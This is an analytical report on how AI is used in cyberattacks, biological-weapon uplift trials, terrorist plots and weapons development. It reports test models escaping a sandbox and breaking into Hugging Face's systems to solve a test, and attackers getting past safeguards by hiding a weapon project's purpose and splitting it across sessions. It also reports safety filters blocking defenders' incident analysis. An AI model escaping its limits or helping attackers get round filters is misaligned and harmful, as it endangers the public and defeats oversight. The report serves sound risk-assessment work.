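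The group stole email from at least eight organisations, more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority, and the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. A person stepped in mainly to refine the agents' written instructions. Anthropic warns that capable attackers could now, "at least in theory", get past new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

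The Chinese-speaking group in Changsha, which included two undergraduates, kept agents searching for unknown flaws even while its members were away. One automated search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. Such lists often contain false alarms, so the true number may be lower. The group also used its own test machines to confirm several new flaws in a major security product. Its members built the tools, read the results and took part in some of the intrusions. They targeted about fifty organisations and stole student records from an education company.

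For the criminals linked to ShinyHunters, AI's main benefit was speed. One intrusion went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another affiliate broke into a software supplier, took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and copied login tokens for more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of that work. The criminals set general goals and often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from, but they still ran the extortion.

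Anthropic also observed these operations through accounts on its own service, and some details come only from the attackers, such as the criminals' claim that they could control an energy company's car chargers in customers' homes. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, so these cases involve weaker AI than the best available. Safeguards and restricted access may explain why it found none, but it could also have missed some misuse.

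### Google's fully automated attack

Google tracks attackers who use models from many companies, so its evidence does not depend on one developer's records. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker had planned to use it widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented that by finding the exploit first. Google's researchers later described a criminal who planned, built and ran a mass password-theft campaign in less than six hours, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity*. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that in August attackers used AI to find and attack hundreds of organisations running PaperCut, a program for managing printers.

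On 16 November, Google reported what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI carried out with no human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which Google calls exploit_agent. Because the code changed by a software patch shows where the flaw was, the system compares the old and new versions, works out the flaw, writes an exploit and launches it.

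People still built the system and gave it access to several AI models. Its targets were mostly French media, entertainment and education websites, which suggests that someone also set the general direction. But nobody had to approve each attack, whereas the hackers in the 2025 campaign did.

Google knows about exploit_agent because the tool's operators left a server exposed on the internet. The server held their tools and data stolen from victims. It also held comments in Russian, but Google did not name a group or state. The files are strong evidence of what the operators built and that they had real victims, but weaker evidence of how often the system succeeded.

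Automated attacks still have weaknesses. Google found that current tools favour speed over stealth and leave traces that make them easier to catch. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used on many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. Even so, the tools are spreading. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in the loop* (Markovic, 2026) reports an FBI warning about ARTEX, a free security-testing program. Attackers had been using it since at least August against banks, governments, energy companies and health organisations.

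### The Hugging Face break-in

An AI system had broken into a company four months before Google's announcement, without anyone directing or intending it. In July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face discovered that a swarm of AI agents had got into its internal systems. Hugging Face did not know who was responsible until OpenAI traced the attack to its own models.

OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it did not plan to release. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it ran the test in an environment meant to have no open connection to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in a service inside that environment and used it to get out. They then looked for material on Hugging Face that might help them solve the test. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's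 production systems and downloaded four private collections of code. They also ran their own code on 41 of its servers.

The incident is evidence of AI's hacking ability, though not of misuse, because no person was trying to harm Hugging Face. The models found new flaws, combined them with passwords that people had carelessly left online, and kept up a complicated attack for days. Someone with a similar model that lacked safeguards could presumably order such an attack on purpose. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during tests before release.

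An ordinary customer could not easily have done the same with OpenAI's public service. OpenAI believes its safeguards there would have detected the activity as unsafe. The greater worry is stolen weights or a future open-weight model, which would lack those safeguards.

The incident also showed that safeguards can hinder defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. They ran the model on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in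 the records from being sent outside the company.

Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but does not conclude that developers should drop their safeguards. A small organisation without the computers or staff to do this could still be left without a model it can use during an attack.

### Flaws in secret systems and in encryption

In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Claude Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive, classified government systems within hours. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, stresses that US intelligence agencies were testing their own defences and that nobody claimed an outsider had got in. The story depends on this one official, who did not say that Mythos had exploited the flaws and gave no public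 details of how serious they were. If the account is right, even organisations with unusually strong reasons to protect their systems had missed flaws that AI could find quickly.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced a discovery that could affect far more people. While testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it, and it relies on mathematical problems meant to be too hard to solve without the key. In February, Bengio and colleagues had listed breaking encryption among the tasks that AI lacked the numerical skill to do.

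These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so they are harder to deal with than an ordinary software flaw. A company can fix a faulty program with an update, but if an encryption method is weak, everyone who relies on it has to switch to another. The two developers say the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

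It is unclear how urgent the problem is. The developers say there is no immediate threat to the public, and three US agencies said the same in a statement on 2 December. But the NSA, one of the three, issued its own notice that day calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both could be true, since an attacker might record encrypted messages now and read them once a practical method exists. The developers have not named the affected algorithms or published their methods, so outside experts cannot judge how soon that might be.

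In both cases defenders seem to have found the weaknesses first, which gives them a chance to act before an attacker does. They may not have long, since American companies, as Anthropic and OpenAI point out, are not the only ones doing such research.

### Who gains when both sides have AI?

Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that government hackers keep their advantage in long, carefully targeted operations. Smaller criminal groups benefit because AI does work that they might otherwise have had to hire a specialist to do.

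It is harder to say whether attackers gain more than defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, offer a way to think about this. They start with a function that gives the success an attacker can expect from what each side invests:

expected success = F(attacker's investment, defender's investment)

One measure of the offence-defence balance is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment the attacker needs to reach a chosen level of success. A higher ratio means attacking is easier. If a defender spends $1 million and an attacker needs $3 million to succeed, the ratio is one third. Earlier writers often assumed that this ratio would stay the same if both sides doubled their spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that it can change, and that in some conflicts, as both sides spend more, it shifts first in the attacker's favour and later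 in the defender's.

They give the example of a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall is of little use because the enemy can go round it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as good. When both sides invest little, extra resources help the attacker find gaps that the defender has not covered. With enough investment, the defender closes nearly all the gaps.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this could work for software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find the same share of them, independently of each other. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only those that the defender missed:

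usable flaws = 100 × share the attacker finds × share the defender misses

| Share of flaws each side finds (invented) | Expected usable flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | about 10% |

When attackers and defenders both get better AI, attackers benefit until each side finds half the security flaws, and defenders benefit after that. But an attacker may need only one flaw, and even when each side finds 90% of them, the attacker has almost certainly found one the defender missed. Defenders may therefore have to find nearly all the flaws before they feel much safer.

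Real software differs from this example in ways that could help either side. Developers keep adding code, which brings new flaws. But if both sides use similar AI models, they will probably tend to find the same flaws. That favours a defender who searches first, and a software maker can search its own code before releasing it. Bengio and colleagues point out, however, that operators of critical systems need reliable tools before they can adopt AI, while an attacker can accept many failures.

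### The race to install repairs

Finding and repairing a flaw protects only those who install the repair. Suppose 10,000 companies use a program when its maker publishes a patch. Each day a fixed share of the companies that are still unprotected install it. The attackers need some time to turn the patch into an exploit, and then they hit every company that is still unprotected. All the numbers are invented:

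| Time until the exploit is ready | Victims if 10% install each day | Victims if 30% install each day | Victims if 80% install each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2,288 | 68 | 0 |
| 3 days | 7,290 | 3,430 | 80 |
| 1 day | 9,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

If 10% of the remaining unpatched companies install the patch each day and AI cuts the attackers' preparation from 14 days to one, the number of victims roughly quadruples. To bring it back down to the original 2,288, about 77% of the companies would have to install the patch on the first day. Many organisations patch far more slowly than that, as the 2017 attacks with the NSA's leaked tools showed.

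AI that finds flaws for defenders can make organisations that are slow to install patches less safe. A system like exploit_agent can use each patch to locate the flaw it fixes, so more patches mean more exploits against anyone who delays. Companies that update automatically may become safer while hospitals, schools and small firms with old equipment become easier to attack. Asking whether AI favours attack or defence overall can hide this difference.

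### Is hacking doing more damage overall?

The evidence on total harm is much weaker than the evidence on individual attacks. Bengio and colleagues collected industry figures for 2024 and 2025, including a 92.7% rise in the amount of data stolen by ten major ransomware families and an 87% rise in a year in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations. They judged that AI's contribution to such increases was limited and that other causes probably mattered more. Better detection can also make attacks seem more common.

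The effect looks larger in more recent figures. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026. The monthly average was 11 earlier in the year and eight in 2025, according to Otto. Markovic adds that newly disclosed flaws and exploits both nearly doubled between January and August. These increases roughly fit the early part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where both sides find more flaws and attackers still find plenty to use. But August could be an unusual month, and defenders found some of the newly disclosed flaws and can now repair them.

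These figures count flaws, attacks and stolen data, not how much money victims lost or how long their services were down. A hundred small break-ins may cost less than one that shuts a port. Even with good figures on losses, it would be hard to separate out AI's share, because victims often can't tell whether attackers used AI, and attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no records with its developer.

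## Could AI help small groups cause mass deaths?

The material for a nuclear bomb is very hard to make. That slowed the Soviet Union in the 1940s and has so far kept nuclear weapons out of private hands. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Bostrom (2019) imagines physicists in the 1930s discovering that anyone can cause a nuclear explosion with some metal, glass and electricity. Governments could ban nuclear research, but the secret would probably get out, and they could hardly ban metal, glass and electricity. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a country of 300 million people would have 300 of them.

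Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless the world changes a great deal. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of his argument, gives his threshold for devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He thinks today's world is exposed because police have little ability to stop people before they act, countries have little ability to solve problems together, and people's motives vary so much that a few will want destruction. His example of a dangerous technology is a set of home biology tools that would let anyone with basic training kill millions.

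In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups, and he warns against relying too heavily on governance to prevent it. That warning matters because the obvious remedy for easily made weapons is close surveillance of everyone, which would be dangerous under a bad government. Bostrom does not claim to have shown that his hypothesis is true, but the thought experiment does show that people's safety could depend on how hard a weapon happens to be to make. For biological weapons, that difficulty depends in practice on laboratories and the people who work in them.

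### What earlier groups managed

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, had thousands of members, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and several trained scientists. It spent years trying to make biological weapons. It released bacteria and what it hoped was a toxin in and around Tokyo several times, but these releases do not appear to have killed anyone. In one case the bacteria were a harmless strain.

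The cult's chemists did better and made sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, a year before the Tokyo subway attack. But the cult prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid. The sarin was impure and the members released it crudely, so the attack killed far fewer people than it could have.

An attacker who wants to kill more people with a chemical weapon has to make and deliver more of it, whereas a contagious disease can keep spreading without the attacker's help. This is why most of the worry about mass deaths concerns biological weapons, although chemical weapons have been the more practical choice for terrorists.

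Later groups did no better than Aum. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen recalls that fear of terrorists with such weapons preoccupied the US government after the attacks of September 2001 and helped lead it into war in Iraq. In the years that followed, terrorists only experimented with crude versions of these weapons, which killed few people.

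Bergen nonetheless thinks the danger is now real. He argues that terrorists are often well educated, and that AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of living things) will probably let them create pathogens that earlier militants could not. He also finds the current warnings more believable because they come from the leaders of AI companies rather than politicians. That is a weak reason, since those leaders may gain from making their products sound powerful. His argument about terrorists' abilities is stronger, and researchers can test at least part of it.

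### Skills that are hard to write down

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, has made the best-known case for doubting that information alone is enough to make a biological weapon. Her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* draws on the history of state programmes and on interviews with scientists who worked in them. Even with written instructions, these scientists often struggled to repeat a colleague's results or move a process to a new site. Much of what they needed was tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and by watching others, such as how to notice that a culture looks unhealthy. This knowledge was spread across teams, so a programme needed good managers and people who talked freely to each other. A group in hiding has trouble with both, and Aum fits this account well.

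AI can replace some of this. A chatbot can explain a procedure at the user's level, suggest why an experiment failed and comment on a photograph of the result. The user can consult it at any time without making a colleague suspicious. It cannot supply materials or give a beginner manual skill, and its advice is limited by what the user thinks to mention.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, thinks people are too reassured by the idea that attackers would need tacit knowledge. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on the roughly 60 years of laboratory experience that they and four colleagues have between them. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which many people learn. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence comes mostly from ambitious programmes to make reliable weapons in quantity, so both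 sides could be right about different kinds of attack.

### The early trials

The first trials found little uplift from AI in biology. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack on paper, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Experts judged how workable the plans were. The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. An early study of GPT-4 also found no statistically significant effect.

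These results are now mainly of historical interest. RAND tested models from the summer of 2023, and 15 teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the outcome of such a trial also depends heavily on who takes part and what resources they get. A trial with students is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do.

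### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial with real laboratory work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers, mainly from the research group Active Site, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Over 39 four-hour sessions, everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus, using a harmless virus. The researchers trained them only in safety and, before splitting them into groups, in how to use AI.

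The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did, and five without it. The researchers had expected far more successes, and so had the specialists and experienced forecasters they consulted.

| Share completing the central tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
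| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. So few participants succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Among participants with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

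Participants without AI became more convinced over the weeks that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less impressed by it. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique from a video than from a description. Participants who used AI more did not succeed more often at growing cells.

The trial also produced mixed evidence about tacit knowledge. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the group without AI managed it. Participants had more trouble choosing the right pieces of DNA and joining them together, a task that involved a good deal of desk work.

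### Bad advice or clumsy hands?

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a reanalysis of that DNA task, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They read the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people with AI as having chosen the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which suggested that most people failed at the lab work.

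The notebooks showed that many participants had ordered the right pieces along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and the 12 who succeeded were 41% of that group. Some of the failures that had looked like a lack of manual skill therefore began with a poor plan, and the models had often given incorrect advice.

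The 41% is probably somewhat too high, because the people who got the plan right may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the others might have failed in the lab even with a correct plan. Still, they found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so the 2025 trial is a weaker guide to current models.

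### Why a high test score may not help a beginner

AI looks much more useful for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, mostly did one long computer task each, either with AI or without. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it. Those using AI also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four tests where a comparison was possible.

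This study and the laboratory trial used models of the same generation, so newer technology cannot explain the gap between their results. One reason for the gap is that experts write the test questions, using precise terms and including the relevant facts, while a beginner at a bench may not know what has gone wrong or which detail to mention. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than beginners who used them, which suggests that people ignored good answers or asked poor questions.

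The data in tests also tends to be too tidy. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, which introduced a set of 100 everyday laboratory tasks in November 2026, pointed out that many existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers. Real laboratory work produces failed experiments, blurry pictures and conflicting observations.

A long procedure also leaves less room for error than a test, where nine correct answers out of ten is an excellent mark. Getting nine steps out of ten right may produce nothing usable. If each of 20 steps had a 90% chance of going right and no mistake could be repaired, the procedure would work only about 12% of the time.

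Whichever measure is better, it is worrying that about 90% of participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm, despite the models' safeguards.

### Stronger models and more skilled users

No published trial appears to have repeated the eight weeks of laboratory work using models from late 2026. The newer evidence comes from smaller or less direct tests, and it is mixed.

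The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that Beam's developer ran before releasing the model. The trial compared how much Beam and Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, helped beginners plan how to recreate a dangerous virus. It involved no laboratory work. The developer concluded that neither model gave beginners material help, but noted that the sample was small and that one result was an outlier. Such a trial could miss a real effect. The comparison with Kimi K3 is useful for the narrower question of whether releasing Beam would add to what people could already download.

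AI agents still have trouble deciding what to do next in a laboratory. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a company preprint, tested five agents on 20 decisions from real records of drug and genetics research. The agents had to choose the next step without seeing what the scientists had done. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge to choose well but did not apply it. An expert could easily supply such a hint, but a beginner usually could not.

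The British government's testers also report that models have become better at biology questions but still struggle to design a working piece of DNA from start to finish (EconoTimes, *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*, 2026). Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic intelligence service MI5, warned in October that AI could change the threat from biological weapons.

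All this suggests that complete beginners may not be the greatest concern. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that users with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can recognise a bad answer. Experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The review adds that a model connected to software tools can do more than the same model alone, and may give help that the model alone would refuse. Most published trials recruit beginners, so they could miss the group that benefits most.

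### When help with one step matters

An attack needs several things to go right, and a simple model shows where AI's help would count. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of their chances:

chance of success = planning × materials × production × secrecy × release

All the numbers below are invented. They describe an untrained group that makes one attempt.

| Invented case | Planning | Materials | Production | Secrecy | Release | Overall |
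|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50% | 20% | 2% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| AI makes planning perfect | 100% | 20% | 2% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 5,000 |
| AI raises production tenfold | 50% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| AI doubles every step | 100% | 40% | 4% | 100% | 20% | about 1 in 300 |
| Everything perfect except production | 100% | 100% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 1 in 50 |

Raising the chance of a good plan from 50% to 100% only doubles the group's overall chance of success. Production starts at 2%, so improving it could raise the overall chance much more. Trials that ask people to write a plan therefore test a step where AI may help a lot but make little difference to the overall chance.

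Small gains can still compound. If AI made each of the five steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the overall chance of success would rise more than fivefold. But nobody has measured such gains across all the steps of an attack. Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.4 covers only some of the work, because they provided the laboratory and the materials.

The weakest step also differs between groups. Aum could make sarin but released it badly, so better advice on production alone might not have changed much. A skilled scientist working alone might manage the laboratory work easily but be unable to get the materials without attracting attention.

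The example allows only one attempt, but real groups can try again. If each attempt at production has a 2% chance of working and the attempts are independent, a group that can try 20 times has about a 33% chance of at least one success. An AI that explained each failure would improve later attempts. Groups with money, time and somewhere private to work would be best placed to benefit.

### What forecasters expect

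In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records about the overall risk. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% per year. That rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Over ten years, those figures amount to about 3% and 14%. With mandatory screening of DNA orders and stronger safeguards on AI models, the median estimate fell to 0.4% per year.

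Most of the specialists did not expect AI to do so well on the test before 2030, but it already had by the time the institute published their forecasts. Zhang and colleagues cite a result in which the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists on the same test.

The fivefold increase in the specialists' estimate, to 1.5% a year, is better evidence of how seriously they take the danger than of how large it is. They were guessing about a very rare event, with no similar epidemic to learn from. They also tied the higher figure to a written test, and the laboratory trial later showed that such a test may reveal little about beginners. The forecasters in that trial predicted that AI would more than double the success rate, and it did not. They were forecasting something different, but their error is a reason to expect that people who forecast AI's effect on biology may overestimate it.

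### Research that might be harmless

Real cases are harder to interpret than trials, because outsiders rarely know what a biologist intends. In its September 2026 account of misuse, Anthropic described five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons. It had banned the users for reasons that included hiding that they were in countries where Claude was not available. But it called them "working scientists" and did not claim that they meant harm.

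In May 2026, one of Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such work can help develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The researchers seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. They were using a reseller's platform that served dozens of life scientists, and its developers arranged for other companies' models to answer requests that Claude refused. Anthropic closed the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

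Another researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited this person to two older or smaller ones, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. In a third case, the more capable Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a complete grant application about a family of viruses that includes smallpox. The filters allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone keep a virus dangerous.

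The last two cases involved toxins that might become medicines or weapons. One of these researchers asked Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in official progress reports, which could indicate a secret weapons project or ordinary caution about unpublished work. The filters mostly let this research through because Anthropic had designed them to keep known weapons of mass death away from beginners.

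Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Even the scientists involved may not know what their work is for. The company cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

These cases provide little evidence about small groups, since most of the users seem to have been trained scientists with state support. They do fit the view that skilled people gain the most from AI. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published evidence of this kind before. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that one of its researchers had announced two days earlier that he was resigning because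 he thought AI developers were not acting responsibly. Anthropic therefore had reasons to want to look vigilant, although admitting that its model had helped with some of this research does not make it look good.

### What terrorists ask chatbots

Terrorists' intent is usually clearer, and their weapons are much simpler. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (2026) analyses twelve violent plots in which the attackers used chatbots. It opens with the case of a teenager in Montreal. Police arrested the teenager there in August on suspicion of planning a school attack, possibly with the help of AI.

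The count of plots involving chatbots is probably too low, because police do not always find or publish a suspect's conversations with a chatbot. The count will also rise as more people use chatbots for everyday questions, whether or not AI makes attacks easier.

Members of the jihadist group Boko Haram told Cambridge University researchers in interviews that the group uses chatbots to make its explosives more powerful and to improve its tactics, according to ICCT. One interviewee said that they "use it a lot". The researchers also found that jihadist organisations give their regional branches training and guidelines on AI.

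Better explosives could raise the death toll of an attack from a few people to dozens. Causing a pandemic would take different skills, which most of these groups have shown little sign of having. But they already turn to chatbots when they get stuck. If a future model could guide a beginner through the laboratory steps that most of the volunteers failed in 2025, militants would readily try it.

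## Does AI help weaker forces build better weapons?

Hardly any militant groups have the skills to make a biological weapon, but many already build rockets and armed drones. These weapons often miss, partly because writing good guidance software takes trained engineers. AI can now do some of that work. In its September 2026 account of misuse, Anthropic described six cases of people using Claude to work on conventional weapons: one in Yemen, two in Russia and three in China. The Yemen case is the most relevant to weaker forces, because Russia and China have large arms industries.

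### The rocket builders in Yemen

A cell in northern Yemen was developing three weapons. The first was a guided rocket, steered by a cheap phone-type computer, that would home in on its target at the end of its flight. The second was a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km. The third was a family of missiles, including one with a hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and steers towards the target at more than five times the speed of sound.

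The cell used Claude Code in place of software engineers. Claude adapted a free autopilot program to the rocket's computer, wrote code to steer the rocket and estimate its position, and ran simulated flights. The cell's members managed several copies of Claude, using one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. Safeguards blocked many of their requests. But they hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions, so no single session revealed the whole project.

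They then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours they were asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they ever fielded a working weapon, and it does not mention a test of either of the larger missiles. The 2,000 km range and the glide vehicle were both goals, and the glide vehicle would also have to survive extreme heat. An earlier case also gives reason to doubt such ambitions. *Decoding Houthi Hypersonic Missile Attack Claims On MSC Sarah V* examined a claim by the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls northwestern Yemen, to have fired a hypersonic missile at a container ship, and concluded that the weapon was probably a ballistic missile from Iran.

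Anthropic does not say who the cell worked for. Naharnet's *Anthropic says Yemen fighters used AI to seek guided weapons* (2026) mentions a Houthi offensive under way at the time, but a link between the cell and the Houthis is only a plausible guess. If the cell worked for the Houthis, it was seeking a range they already had. They have attacked targets 2,000 km away with missiles, according to The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, but all their advanced weapons are Iranian designs. Writing their own guidance software could make them less dependent on Iran, even if it did not increase their missiles' range.

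Anthropic banned the cell's accounts, but by then the members had built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude. They presumably kept the code Claude had already written.

### Code, motors and copper wire

A guided missile needs a body, a motor, fuel, explosives, sensors, a computer and software. The Century Foundation reports that the Houthis make missile bodies, rocket fuel and explosives themselves but rely on Iran for designs, guidance systems and parts such as fins and motors. AI could help with the designs and the guidance software, but someone still has to make or buy the sensors and the motor.

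Conflict Armament Research's *Analysing Houthi Missile Components* covers more than 800 missile and drone parts seized in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. In *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran*, AlTaher (2026) reports that only 5% were made in Iran and the rest came from 16 other countries and territories. Many arrived as kits, with codes showing which weapon each part belonged to. The Houthis are also trying to make more at home. Containers seized at the port of Aden in 2025 held precision lathes, robotic welders and equipment for making circuit boards.

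In spring 2026, just after Yemeni government forces stopped a ship carrying copper wire, the analyst Abo Alasrar argued that Houthi workshops need imported parts at every level, down to basic wiring. She considers fuel the main limit on launches. Even established designs often fail. Of the 101 ballistic missiles that Israel says the Houthis fired at it between September 2024 and July 2025, 38 failed outright.

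Testing is also hard to replace. A simulation includes only the problems its makers thought of, and a real rocket may shake, bend or heat up in ways they didn't expect. AI can study the data from a failed launch and suggest a cause, which may shorten the wait before the next attempt, but each attempt uses up another motor. In a hypothetical missile project, two years of programming are followed by three years of building and testing. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project still takes 3.2 years.

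### The cases in Russia and China

Apart from the Yemen case, the case closest to a small independent group involved Russian freelancers who wanted to build a swarm of attack drones. They used Claude to write software for sharing information between drones, tracking targets and determining when to detonate. The drones were meant to select targets, including people, without a human decision. The team trained its recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine, tested the swarm in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not describe any flights, and it could not verify the team's claims of Russian government funding.

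A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software that ranks an enemy's radars and air-defence sites and plans which to jam first. Partway through, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher also ran another model on a private network, where a ban by Anthropic could not affect it. Another user in China drafted a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and had Claude act as a hostile reviewer after each draft.

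Two users turned to Claude for help with purchasing and research rather than weapons design. A procurement manager in Moscow used it to look for foreign suppliers of goods with both civilian and military uses, and to write emails that hid the Russian buyers. Each request looked like ordinary office work, so this kind of misuse is hard to catch. A Chinese defence writer used Claude to research foreign microwave weapons, including one for disabling drone swarms, and to write briefings for senior officials.

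In these six cases, AI saved time on programming, reading and paperwork. A large arms industry also does a lot of this work, so the cases don't show that AI helps weaker forces more than strong ones.

### Can a model write guidance software alone?

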